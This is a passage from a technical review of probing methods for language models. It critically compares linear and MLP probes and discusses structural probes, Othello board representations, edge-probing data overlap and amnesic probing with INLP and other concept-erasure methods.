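| Mistral, Hinglish | under 1% | 0.893 | 0.699 | 0.977 | 0.966 |

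For Mistral on Hinglish prompts, the hidden layer lowered the AUC from 0.893 to 0.699. Singh attributed this to overfitting, and the rest of the table supports that explanation. In the top five rows, where both classes are reasonably common, the MLP is ahead in all ten comparisons, by an average of 0.008. In the bottom four, where faithful answers are rare, it is behind in all eight, by an average of 0.039.

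At most 22 of Mistral's answers to the 2,242 Hinglish questions were faithful. The study trained each probe on two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest, so each training set had at most about 15 faithful answers, but a 64-unit MLP on Mistral's 4,096-number vectors has more than 262,000 weights. The scores are also imprecise because each test set had only about seven faithful answers.

The comparison may have favored the linear probe. Singh describes giving the rarer class more weight when training the linear probe but doesn't mention doing so for the MLP. The layer was also one that had suited the linear probe, as in the medical study. The loss of 0.194 is therefore good evidence that an MLP can fail badly on small, unbalanced data, but not that a carefully trained MLP would have done as badly.

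Even small differences between probes can change a ranking of models. On English prompts, Qwen2.5 scores just ahead of Llama 3.1 with the linear probe, and Mistral comes last. With the MLP, Mistral comes first and Llama 3.1 last. The scores are too close for either ranking to be reliable, but a researcher who had trained only one probe might not have noticed this.

### A nonlinear distance between words

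White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, reported a clear gain from nonlinearity without adding a single parameter. They started from a linear method for recovering the syntax of a sentence, which Hewitt and Manning had introduced in 2019. In a dependency tree, the distance between two words is the number of links between them. In "The dog saw the cat", "dog" is one link from "saw" and two from "cat". The structural probe learns a matrix B that makes the distance

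|Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ|

between the vectors of two words as close as possible to their distance in the tree. To recover a tree from these distances, one finds the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total length, known as the minimum spanning tree.

White and colleagues replaced this distance with one based on the radial basis function (RBF), a bell-shaped curve:

d² = 2 − 2 exp(−|Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ|² / 2σ²).

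The constant σ sets the width of the curve. B is the same size as before, which avoids the usual objection that an MLP does better only because it has more weights. Both probes were tested on the final layer of multilingual BERT in six languages. The table shows the percentage of links each probe recovered, and the rank correlation between its distances and the true distances for all pairs of words.

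| Language | Links: linear | Links: RBF | Correlation: linear | Correlation: RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

The RBF probe recovered significantly more links in every language, with gains of 2.6 to 8.4 points. The correlation rose in three languages and fell in the other three. Two other nonlinear distances gave no consistent improvement. White and colleagues inferred that BERT encodes at least some syntax nonlinearly, in a form that suits the RBF. They noted that BERT's attention mechanism, which sets how much each word draws on the others, also uses an exponential function of two transformed vectors.

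The formula gives reason to doubt this inference. Because d increases with |Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ|, the two distances put all pairs of words in the same order for any given matrix B. A minimum spanning tree depends only on that order, because one can build it by repeatedly adding the shortest link from the words already connected to a new word. Rank correlation also depends only on the order. Any RBF probe therefore has a linear counterpart, with the same B, that recovers the same trees and has the same rank correlation.

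The RBF probe must have done better because training found a better B for recovering links. This probably happened because d² can never exceed 2, while distances in a tree have no such limit. Training can't fit distant pairs well, so it concentrates on close ones, including links, which are pairs at distance one. White and colleagues noticed this focus on nearby words and used it to explain why the correlation did not improve as consistently. The same focus can also explain the gain in links without assuming any nonlinear encoding. The experiment shows that the training objective matters, not that the linear structural probe lacked the capacity to find these trees.

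This makes the result different from the gap on ELMo's dependency edges, where an MLP can compute scores that a bilinear probe can't. It also shows that equal parameter counts aren't enough to make a comparison fair.

### Redefining the labels in Othello

The Othello model is a better example of a real gain from nonlinearity, and of how changing the labels can remove it. The original probes classified each square as "empty", "black" or "white". A nonlinear probe could recover the board from the model's vectors, but linear probes did much worse. Linear probes succeeded once Nanda and colleagues relabelled the pieces "mine" and "yours".

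The rules of the game may explain why the model would represent pieces this way. A legal move has to trap at least one of the opponent's pieces between two of the player's own. The model can use the same rule on every turn if it tracks whose pieces they are, but it needs separate versions for Black and White if it tracks colours.

Suppose, then, that a weighted sum m of the model's vector is +1 when the piece on a certain square belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Consider what happens to a linear probe for colour:

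1. When Black is to move, "mine" means black. The probe can use m as its score for black.
2. When White is to move, "mine" means white. The probe now needs −m as its score for black.
3. The training data contain about as many turns of each kind. No fixed multiple of m is right for both, and the best compromise is to give m a weight of zero.
4. With the labels "mine" and "yours", m is the right score on every turn, and the conflict disappears.

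A hidden layer solves the original problem by taking the turn into account. Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and suppose the vector also carries t. One unit can compute g(m + t − 1), which is positive only when the piece is "mine" and Black is to move. Another can compute g(−m − t − 1), which is positive only when the piece is "yours" and White is to move. These are the only two cases in which the piece is black, so the sum of the two units identifies black pieces perfectly.

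The linear probes for colour were right 62% to 75% of the time, but they may have learned next to nothing about colour. A board has 64 squares, play starts with four pieces, and each move adds one, so about 47% of the squares are empty on average over a full game. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every piece would therefore be right about 73% of the time.

When a linear probe fails and an MLP succeeds, another variable may be reversing the meaning of the labels. Splitting the data by that variable can test this. In Othello, a linear probe trained only on Black's turns should recover disc colours well, and so should one trained only on White's turns, with the opposite weights. If both do, the original probe failed because it combined two groups that need different weights, even though the information was linearly readable within each.

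A linear probe can fail even when its labels are sound. The colour of a piece is a legitimate property, but it isn't linearly readable across both kinds of turn if the model stores it only through m and t. Trying many sets of labels also makes it easier to find one that works by chance, so researchers should choose new labels on one part of the data and test them on another. The Othello case shows that a model can have a linear representation of the board even when a linear probe can't find the colours.

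### One property at two different layers

The choice of probe can also change where in a network a property seems to appear. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, studied models that forecast series of measurements. One of these, PatchTST, splits a series into patches of 16 consecutive values and treats each patch like a word. It turns each patch into an embedding, then processes the embeddings with attention, which mixes information between patches, and a feed-forward network, an MLP that works on one patch at a time.

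The researchers probed the vectors before and after each of these steps. Three of the properties they tested describe how a patch varies: its variance (which they call volatility), the average squared jump from one value to the next, and how evenly its variation is spread across frequencies. Probes had to place each patch in one of four groups of similar size, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. A fourth property, whether the patch rises or falls from start to finish, served as a comparison.

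Unusually, Kim and Kim trained the linear probe and the MLP, which had 128 hidden units, on the same data with the same optimiser, learning rate and number of steps. The table shows accuracy at the embedding for one dataset, averaged over nine runs, and how many points each probe gained in the first layer's feed-forward network.

| Property of the patch | Linear: embedding | Linear: gain | MLP: embedding | MLP: gain |
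|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 38.9 | +34.5 | 99.0 | −0.2 |
| Average squared jump | 42.1 | +10.6 | 98.6 | −0.2 |
| Evenness across frequencies | 30.2 | +33.2 | 98.5 | −0.3 |
| Rising or falling | 99.6 | −0.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

A researcher who used only the MLP probe would conclude that the embedding already encodes the variance and that the rest of the layer adds nothing, but if they used only the linear probe, the feed-forward network would seem to create most of the information. Three other datasets show the same pattern, although the linear probe gained only 3 to 5 points on one of them.

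Both conclusions are correct when stated precisely. The embedding is a linear function of the patch's 16 values, plus a vector for its position, so a linear probe on it can compute only weighted sums of those values. Whether a patch rises depends on its last value minus its first, which is such a sum. Its variance depends on the squares of the values, so no weighted sum can express it. But the embedding preserves all 16 values, so an MLP can recover them and learn to calculate the variance itself.

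The 68-point gain on frequencies is therefore easy to explain without anything the forecasting model has learned, since a suitable MLP could do the same from the raw measurements. The feed-forward network adds linearly usable information by putting some of the result of such a calculation into a form that a weighted sum can extract.

Undertraining can't explain the linear probe's failure at the embedding. When the researchers retrained the probes for different numbers of steps, its accuracy on variance was 38.7% after both 5,000 and 80,000 steps. On the feed-forward network's output, its accuracy kept rising slowly, from 79.7% to 85.4%.

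Kim and Kim had reason to prefer the linear probe because PatchTST makes its forecasts with a final linear layer, which can use only information that is linearly readable by then. Hewitt and colleagues asked for this kind of reason, from outside the theory, when choosing a family of probes. It does not apply directly to BERT's intermediate vectors, which go to further attention and feed-forward layers rather than straight to a linear one.

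### A gain over a probe that nobody trained

A comparison can also overstate the value of a hidden layer if the baseline is weak. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tested whether the vectors of six language models contained the answers to 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, the first letter of a word or the usual colour of an object. The first method was the logit lens, which requires no training and applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate vector to find the highest-scoring words. A method succeeded if the right answer was among its top ten words at least 10% of the time at some layer.

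The logit lens succeeded on 61 of the 72 pairs of task and model. Rescaling and shifting each dimension before applying the output layer added one more. An MLP with 1,024 hidden units succeeded on five of the remaining ten, and every method failed on the other five. The paper describes the information in the five pairs that the MLP added as nonlinearly encoded.

The experiment can't show whether the hidden layer helped, because it did not include a trained linear probe. The logit lens is linear apart from a normalisation step, but it is limited to the directions that the model's output layer uses, whereas a trained linear probe could use any direction. The MLP's successes may therefore be due entirely to training on labelled examples, with no contribution from the hidden layer.

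Training isn't always an advantage either. For Gemma 2, the logit lens found the past tense of verbs 67% of the time and the MLP never did. The researchers tested the MLP on words absent from its training data, and most verbs have their own past-tense form, so the required answers had probably never been among its training labels. The logit lens uses the model's output layer, which has weights for every word in the model's vocabulary.

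Because of the control task, the researchers counted object colour as a failure for the MLP on all six models. The MLP's top ten words included the right colour 82% to 88% of the time, but when the researchers shuffled the colours among the objects and retrained the probe, it scored 88% to 99%. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe can score well by always listing the common ones.

Some of the five successes are more convincing than others, even with a control. The clearest is the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2, where the MLP scored 91% and its control 35%. The weakest is capital cities in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, where the MLP scored 11.8% and its control 0.7%. The test set for capitals had 18 countries, each with eight phrasings of the question, so this gap is equivalent to getting two countries right in every phrasing. The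 researchers also picked the best of 16 layers, which makes a small gap more likely to arise by chance.

### When a gain is informative

A gain is evidence about the hidden layer only if the probes are otherwise as similar as possible. But a penalty or BERT layer that suits a linear probe may not suit an MLP, so each probe should get its own, chosen on validation data from the same number of options. The medical and Hinglish studies chose the layer using the linear probe's results, which probably made their MLPs look worse. It also helps to start training the MLP from the linear solution, as Spiridonov and colleagues did with their decoders. If the MLP then scores lower than the linear probe on new data, the cause is overfitting and not a failure to find the linear solution.

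Both probes also need to be tested on the same control task. A hidden layer that adds 3 points to the real task and 20 to the control task has mostly made it easier to memorise labels. Some controls can't reveal this. Kim and Kim gave every patch its own random label, so their control doesn't measure capacity, as they acknowledge.

Many differences are also too small for the data. Suppose that two probes take the same n test sentences, and that exactly one of them is right on a share p of these. If the sentences are independent, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about

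√(p/n).

With the 220 test sentences of the first idiom study and p = 10%, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so a gain of 2.7 points, the average for Conneau and colleagues' encoder, would be hard to tell from chance. With their 10,000 test sentences, the standard error would be 0.3 points. Training each probe several times from different random weights shows how much of the difference comes from randomness in training, but it doesn't make up for a small test set.

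A harder test is to evaluate the probes on data with a different topic, style or vocabulary from the training set. The hidden layer's advantage should persist if it reflects something general about the property. If the advantage disappears or reverses, the extra capacity was probably fitting features of the training set. The averaging probe's success on clinical notes suggests that such a test should also include a probe simpler than logistic regression.

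Klubička and colleagues' data already allow this kind of comparison for idioms in BERT. One could train a linear probe and an MLP on their training expressions, test both on the unfamiliar ones, and repeat with different splits. The number of expressions would matter more than the number of sentences, since sentences with the same expression are not independent. If the MLP consistently did better on unfamiliar expressions, that would be good evidence that BERT's vectors carry information about idiomatic use that a linear probe misses.

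## What a probe's accuracy cannot show at any capacity

Even a fair comparison between a linear probe and an MLP shows only which one predicts a property better. It doesn't show what information each probe used or whether BERT uses it too, and changing the probes' capacity can't show this either.

### Neighbouring words inside a single vector

Researchers often give a probe one word's vector at a time, assuming that it can't work out the sentence's grammar without access to the other words. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) challenged this assumption in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*. The "linear context" in the title is the sequence of words before and after the given word, and doesn't refer to linear probes.

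Probes with one hidden layer of 64 units were trained to identify a word's neighbours from that word's BERT-base vector, choosing from 8,282 possible answers. They identified the next word correctly 62.3% of the time at layer 3, and the previous word 51.2% of the time at layer 2. Their best scores were 24.2% for words two places away and 14.7% for words three places away. At layer 0, where BERT has not yet mixed information between words, they were right only 6% to 12% of the time. A single vector from a higher layer therefore contains a good deal of information about the surrounding words.

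Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis holds that a probe learns its task only from the identities of the neighbouring words. Suppose a probe labels "saw" as a verb in "The dog saw the cat". BERT's vector for "saw" may encode that the word is a verb, or it may encode only that "dog" comes before it and "the" after. In the second case, the probe may have learned from its training labels that a word in that position is usually a verb. Its accuracy could be the same in both cases. Kunz and Kuhlmann argued that anyone who claims to have found grammar in the vectors should be able to rule out the context-only explanation.

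A probe can beat all three of the usual baselines just by using context. Two of them, random word vectors and BERT's layer 0, contain no information about a word's neighbours. The third is a control task, where knowing the neighbours doesn't help because the labels depend only on the word itself.

Untrained networks are a stronger baseline because they mix in neighbouring words. Zhang and Bowman found that probes on untrained networks identify neighbouring words better than probes on trained networks but are worse at tagging, which looks like evidence against the context-only hypothesis. Kunz and Kuhlmann replied that a trained network might compress the context more usefully, or keep different parts of it. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis very hard to reject. A vector that stores its context in the form most useful for telling verbs from nouns arguably encodes some grammar.

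Probes find parts of speech most easily in BERT's lower layers and relations between words most easily in the middle ones. Some researchers concluded that BERT processes language in stages, as older software did. The hypothesis also offers another explanation. Kunz and Kuhlmann pointed out that a word's immediate neighbours are easiest to identify from the lower layers and more distant words from the middle layers, which could produce the same pattern.

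### What very restricted probes measured

If BERT had already computed the grammatical structure, its contextual vectors should help a weak probe the most. Kunz and Kuhlmann tested this by comparing layer 6 with layer 0 on two tasks: naming the type of a dependency and deciding whether one word depends on another. They reduced the hidden layer from 64 units to one and the training set from 4,096 examples to 64.

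With very few hidden units, the two layers scored about the same. With little training data (up to 1,024 examples for dependency types and 512 for pairs of words), layer 0 did better. A brief look at the errors suggested that probes on layer 0 were quicker to learn simple relations, such as the one between "the" and its noun. A severely restricted probe may therefore mostly measure how easily it can recognise common words.

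ELMo's context-free vectors are half as long as its first-layer vectors. When Kunz and Kuhlmann repeated each context-free vector to make it the same length, the probe learned faster and outperformed a probe trained on the first layer until it had seen about 2,000 examples. After full training, the probe scored 72.7% without repetition and 72.9% with it, against 85.7% for the first layer. Measures that reward fast learning, such as the online codelength, can therefore give a vector a better score for reasons unrelated to the information it contains.

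Kunz and Kuhlmann concluded that restricted probes can support claims only about how easy a task is to learn from particular vectors. They recommended plotting accuracy over a range of restrictions instead of choosing one.

### Test items that repeat the training data

Some high scores come from overlap between the training and test data. In edge probing, a probe labels a word, a phrase or a pair of phrases using only their vectors. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) examined 17 edge-probing datasets and found that many test items also occur in the training data. It reports that a probe could label 97% of the items in one part-of-speech dataset by exact memorisation, but only 3% in a dataset of relations between nouns.

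They describe these as items that have only one label in training. The 97% seems too high to cover only those items, because Zhang and Bowman's lookup table was right only 89.9% of the time on similar text. The figure more likely includes every word that occurs in the training data.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra trained probes on BERT and on a copy with random weights, then removed the repeated items from the test sets. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. The scores on all items are calculated from the filtered scores and the relative drops they reported.

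| Task | All items: trained BERT | All items: random BERT | Filtered: trained BERT | Filtered: random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.1 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 48.8 |
| Names | 96.9 | 85.0 | 86.6 | 57.3 |
| Type of dependency | 93.1 | 65.2 | 86.9 | 44.1 |
| Whether a dependency exists | 90.1 | 82.2 | 86.7 | 80.1 |

On parts of speech, the gap between trained and random BERT grew from 14 points to 35. The random version lost more than the trained one on 11 of the 17 datasets. Ray Choudhury and Kalra concluded that repeated items largely explain why random encoders had scored so well, and that trained encoders do contain more grammatical knowledge.

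The wider gap is good evidence that training helps a probe with unfamiliar words, but weaker evidence that the vectors encode grammar. Trained vectors place a new word near similar words the probe has already seen, but so do GloVe vectors, which ignore context. Without a baseline such as GloVe, the study can't show that the advantage comes from how BERT represents the sentence.

The last task in the table also shows a drawback of using only a linear probe. On the filtered items, a linear probe scored 64.5% with trained BERT and 63.1% with random BERT, so training seemed to add almost nothing. The MLP's scores for the two models differed by nearly seven points. The input was the average of the two words' vectors, so a linear probe could only add together a separate score for each word and could not detect whether the words fit together.

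Ray Choudhury and Kalra also questioned whether codelength is needed for large datasets. They argued that the number of bits needed to encode a simple probe depends on its number of parameters and the amount of data, not on the vectors. But codelength also includes the bits needed to encode the labels, which do depend on the vectors.

### Testing whether BERT uses a property

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the model's vectors and watch its output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by making BERT "forget" a property. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method introduced in *Null It Out* (2020):

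1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses from every vector. For a single direction w of length one, the new vector is h′ = h − (w·h)w. Since w·w = 1, w·h′ = 0, and the old probe can no longer read anything along w.
3. Train another linear probe on the new vectors and repeat, until no probe does clearly better than always choosing the most common label.

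They then passed the altered vectors to BERT's output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As one control, they removed the same number of random directions. As another, they supplied the correct label for the property and retrained the output layer, to see whether its performance recovered.

The table shows their results for BERT's final layer when the input included the word to be predicted. Before any removal, BERT was right 94% of the time. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

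| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction: property removed | Word prediction: random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, 45 labels | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
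| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but BERT doesn't seem to depend on. Linear probes predicted them about 25 points more accurately than always guessing the most common label, yet removing them from the final layer did no harm when the word was visible. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, removal lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 for phrase ends, slightly more than random removal did. Removing phrase boundaries from some middle layers had a larger effect, so BERT may use them earlier.

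Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between a probe's accuracy for a property and the loss in word prediction when that property is removed (0.085, with a p-value of 0.871). They concluded that high probing accuracy doesn't imply that a model uses the information. The results for phrase boundaries support that conclusion, but the correlation adds little because it covers only six properties and ignores how well a probe would score by always choosing the most common label, which varies from 11% to 86%. Subtracting that score from each probe's accuracy raises the rank correlation to 0.77. The properties also rank in the same order by loss as by number of directions removed, so the loss may partly reflect how much of the vector was left.

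The large drops in accuracy after removing part-of-speech information are also hard to interpret. When the word was masked, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech labels cut BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. The output layer can hardly predict "and" if the vector no longer contains information that the word is a conjunction. Complete removal would therefore damage word prediction even if BERT had no separate representation of parts of speech.

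### What linear removal leaves behind

INLP removes only the information that a linear probe can extract. In *Null It Out*, a linear classifier could perfectly distinguish male-associated from female-associated words by their GloVe vectors. After INLP, the linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, but an MLP with one hidden layer of ReLU units still reached 85.0%. A researcher who checked the removal only with a linear probe would have thought it was complete.

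In the earlier example of two facts that may or may not agree, INLP would find nothing to remove, although a small MLP can detect whether they agree. Even an MLP is not a complete check, since another nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, scored no better than chance on the same GloVe vectors that the MLP could read.

Elazar and colleagues acknowledged this limit. When they removed linearly readable information about the 12 part-of-speech labels from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word unmasked, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. Those layers contain nonlinear steps and could rebuild much of what linear probes had lost. This also weakens their claim that a model can't use information if a probe for it performs at chance, which follows only if the probe can read everything the rest of the model can.

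The problem is smaller at the final layer, where the output layer is roughly linear, but it remains. For example, a linear probe can't read whether Liang and colleagues' number O (−1, 0 or 1) is zero. Yet if three output words have the scores 2O, −2O and 1, the third word has the highest score exactly when O is zero. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) likewise warns that a model may infer a property indirectly after it has been linearly removed, and uses a ReLU MLP to check for leaks.

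Nonlinear methods can remove a property from embeddings, but they also damage other information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) compared three methods for removing a person's gender from BERT vectors of short biographies. Before removal, MLPs predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy and profession with 80.0%. Afterwards, accuracy on gender fell to between 54% and 59%, close to the 53.5% expected from guessing, but accuracy on profession also fell, to between 51% and 66%. If removal does this much damage to other information, a change in BERT's predictions is hard to attribute to the removed property.

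Removing a property completely from vectors may unavoidably make them less useful for a task. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) proves that when the property and the task are correlated, vectors that are still useful for the task must contain some information about the property. For example, if vectors help to tell nurses from surgeons but contain no information about gender across the two professions combined, they must contain some information about gender within at least one of them.

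*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains why some earlier nonlinear methods left the property recoverable. These methods convert each vector into a richer set of features and then remove the property linearly, which protects only against classifiers that are linear in those features. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) gives conditions that guarantee complete removal. The proof assumes that the property is independent of everything else in the vector, but parts of speech are plainly not independent of the words BERT has to predict. The paper also notes that training may not reach the ideal conditions.

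### Did the removal do too much?

Linear removal can also destroy information unrelated to the property. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the original experiments with INLP and two gentler methods, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection removes one direction per label, found by comparing the average vector for that label with the average for the rest. LEACE makes a single linear change that provably prevents any linear predictor from doing better than a constant guess. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each kind of removal, with the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets.

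| Method | Type of dependency | Parts of speech, 45 labels | Parts of speech, 12 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random removal, so it provided no evidence that BERT uses them. INLP removed more than 760 directions in each case, while the other methods removed 41 and 45. With those methods, removing a property always did more damage than random removal. The loss for the 45 part-of-speech labels was 23 to 29 points, compared with 82 in the original study, so most of the original loss probably came from removing other information along with the property. The new figures come from single runs, and they could understate BERT's use of a property if BERT also relies on information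 that linear methods leave behind.

Performance may also drop after removal partly because BERT's output layer has never received the altered vectors as input. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022) reports that after removal, by INLP or by the paper's own method, a classifier trained on the original vectors often no longer works unless it is retrained.

One response is to change the property instead of removing it, as *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) did. In "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", a researcher can alter the vector to represent a plural subject, then check whether BERT switches from "locks" to "lock".

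In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on BERT by measuring how fully each intervention changed the intended property and how little it changed another one. Methods that gave the property a different value were far more reliable than methods that removed it, though none was reliable at every layer. Nonlinear methods worked better in the early and middle layers, and linear ones in the later layers.

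Canby and colleagues used this result to answer earlier critics, who had cited the failures of linear removal as evidence against causal probing in general. The answer is persuasive about removal, but it still has the problems of probing, because Canby and colleagues also used probes to measure whether each intervention had worked. They trained these probes on separate data and found similar results with linear probes and MLPs, so the choice of probe is less likely to have decided the outcome. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same kind of scores to newer models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

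### When no intervention is possible

A researcher who has only stored vectors and cannot run the model on altered ones can still answer some questions fully by probing. If the concern is privacy, an MLP that recovers gender from new people's vectors proves that the vectors leak it, whatever the probe's capacity and whether or not the model uses the information. Similarly, a probe that predicts a model's mistakes on new questions is useful even if the model doesn't use the same signal.

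Claims about how a model organises information should be comparisons that state the probe, the amount of labelled data and the baseline. For example, Klubička and colleagues found that, with their probe and training set, BERT vectors were better than GloVe vectors for recognising idiomatic uses of unfamiliar expressions. That score doesn't show whether BERT marked these sentences as idiomatic or its vectors preserved clues in the surrounding words that the probe learned to associate with idioms.
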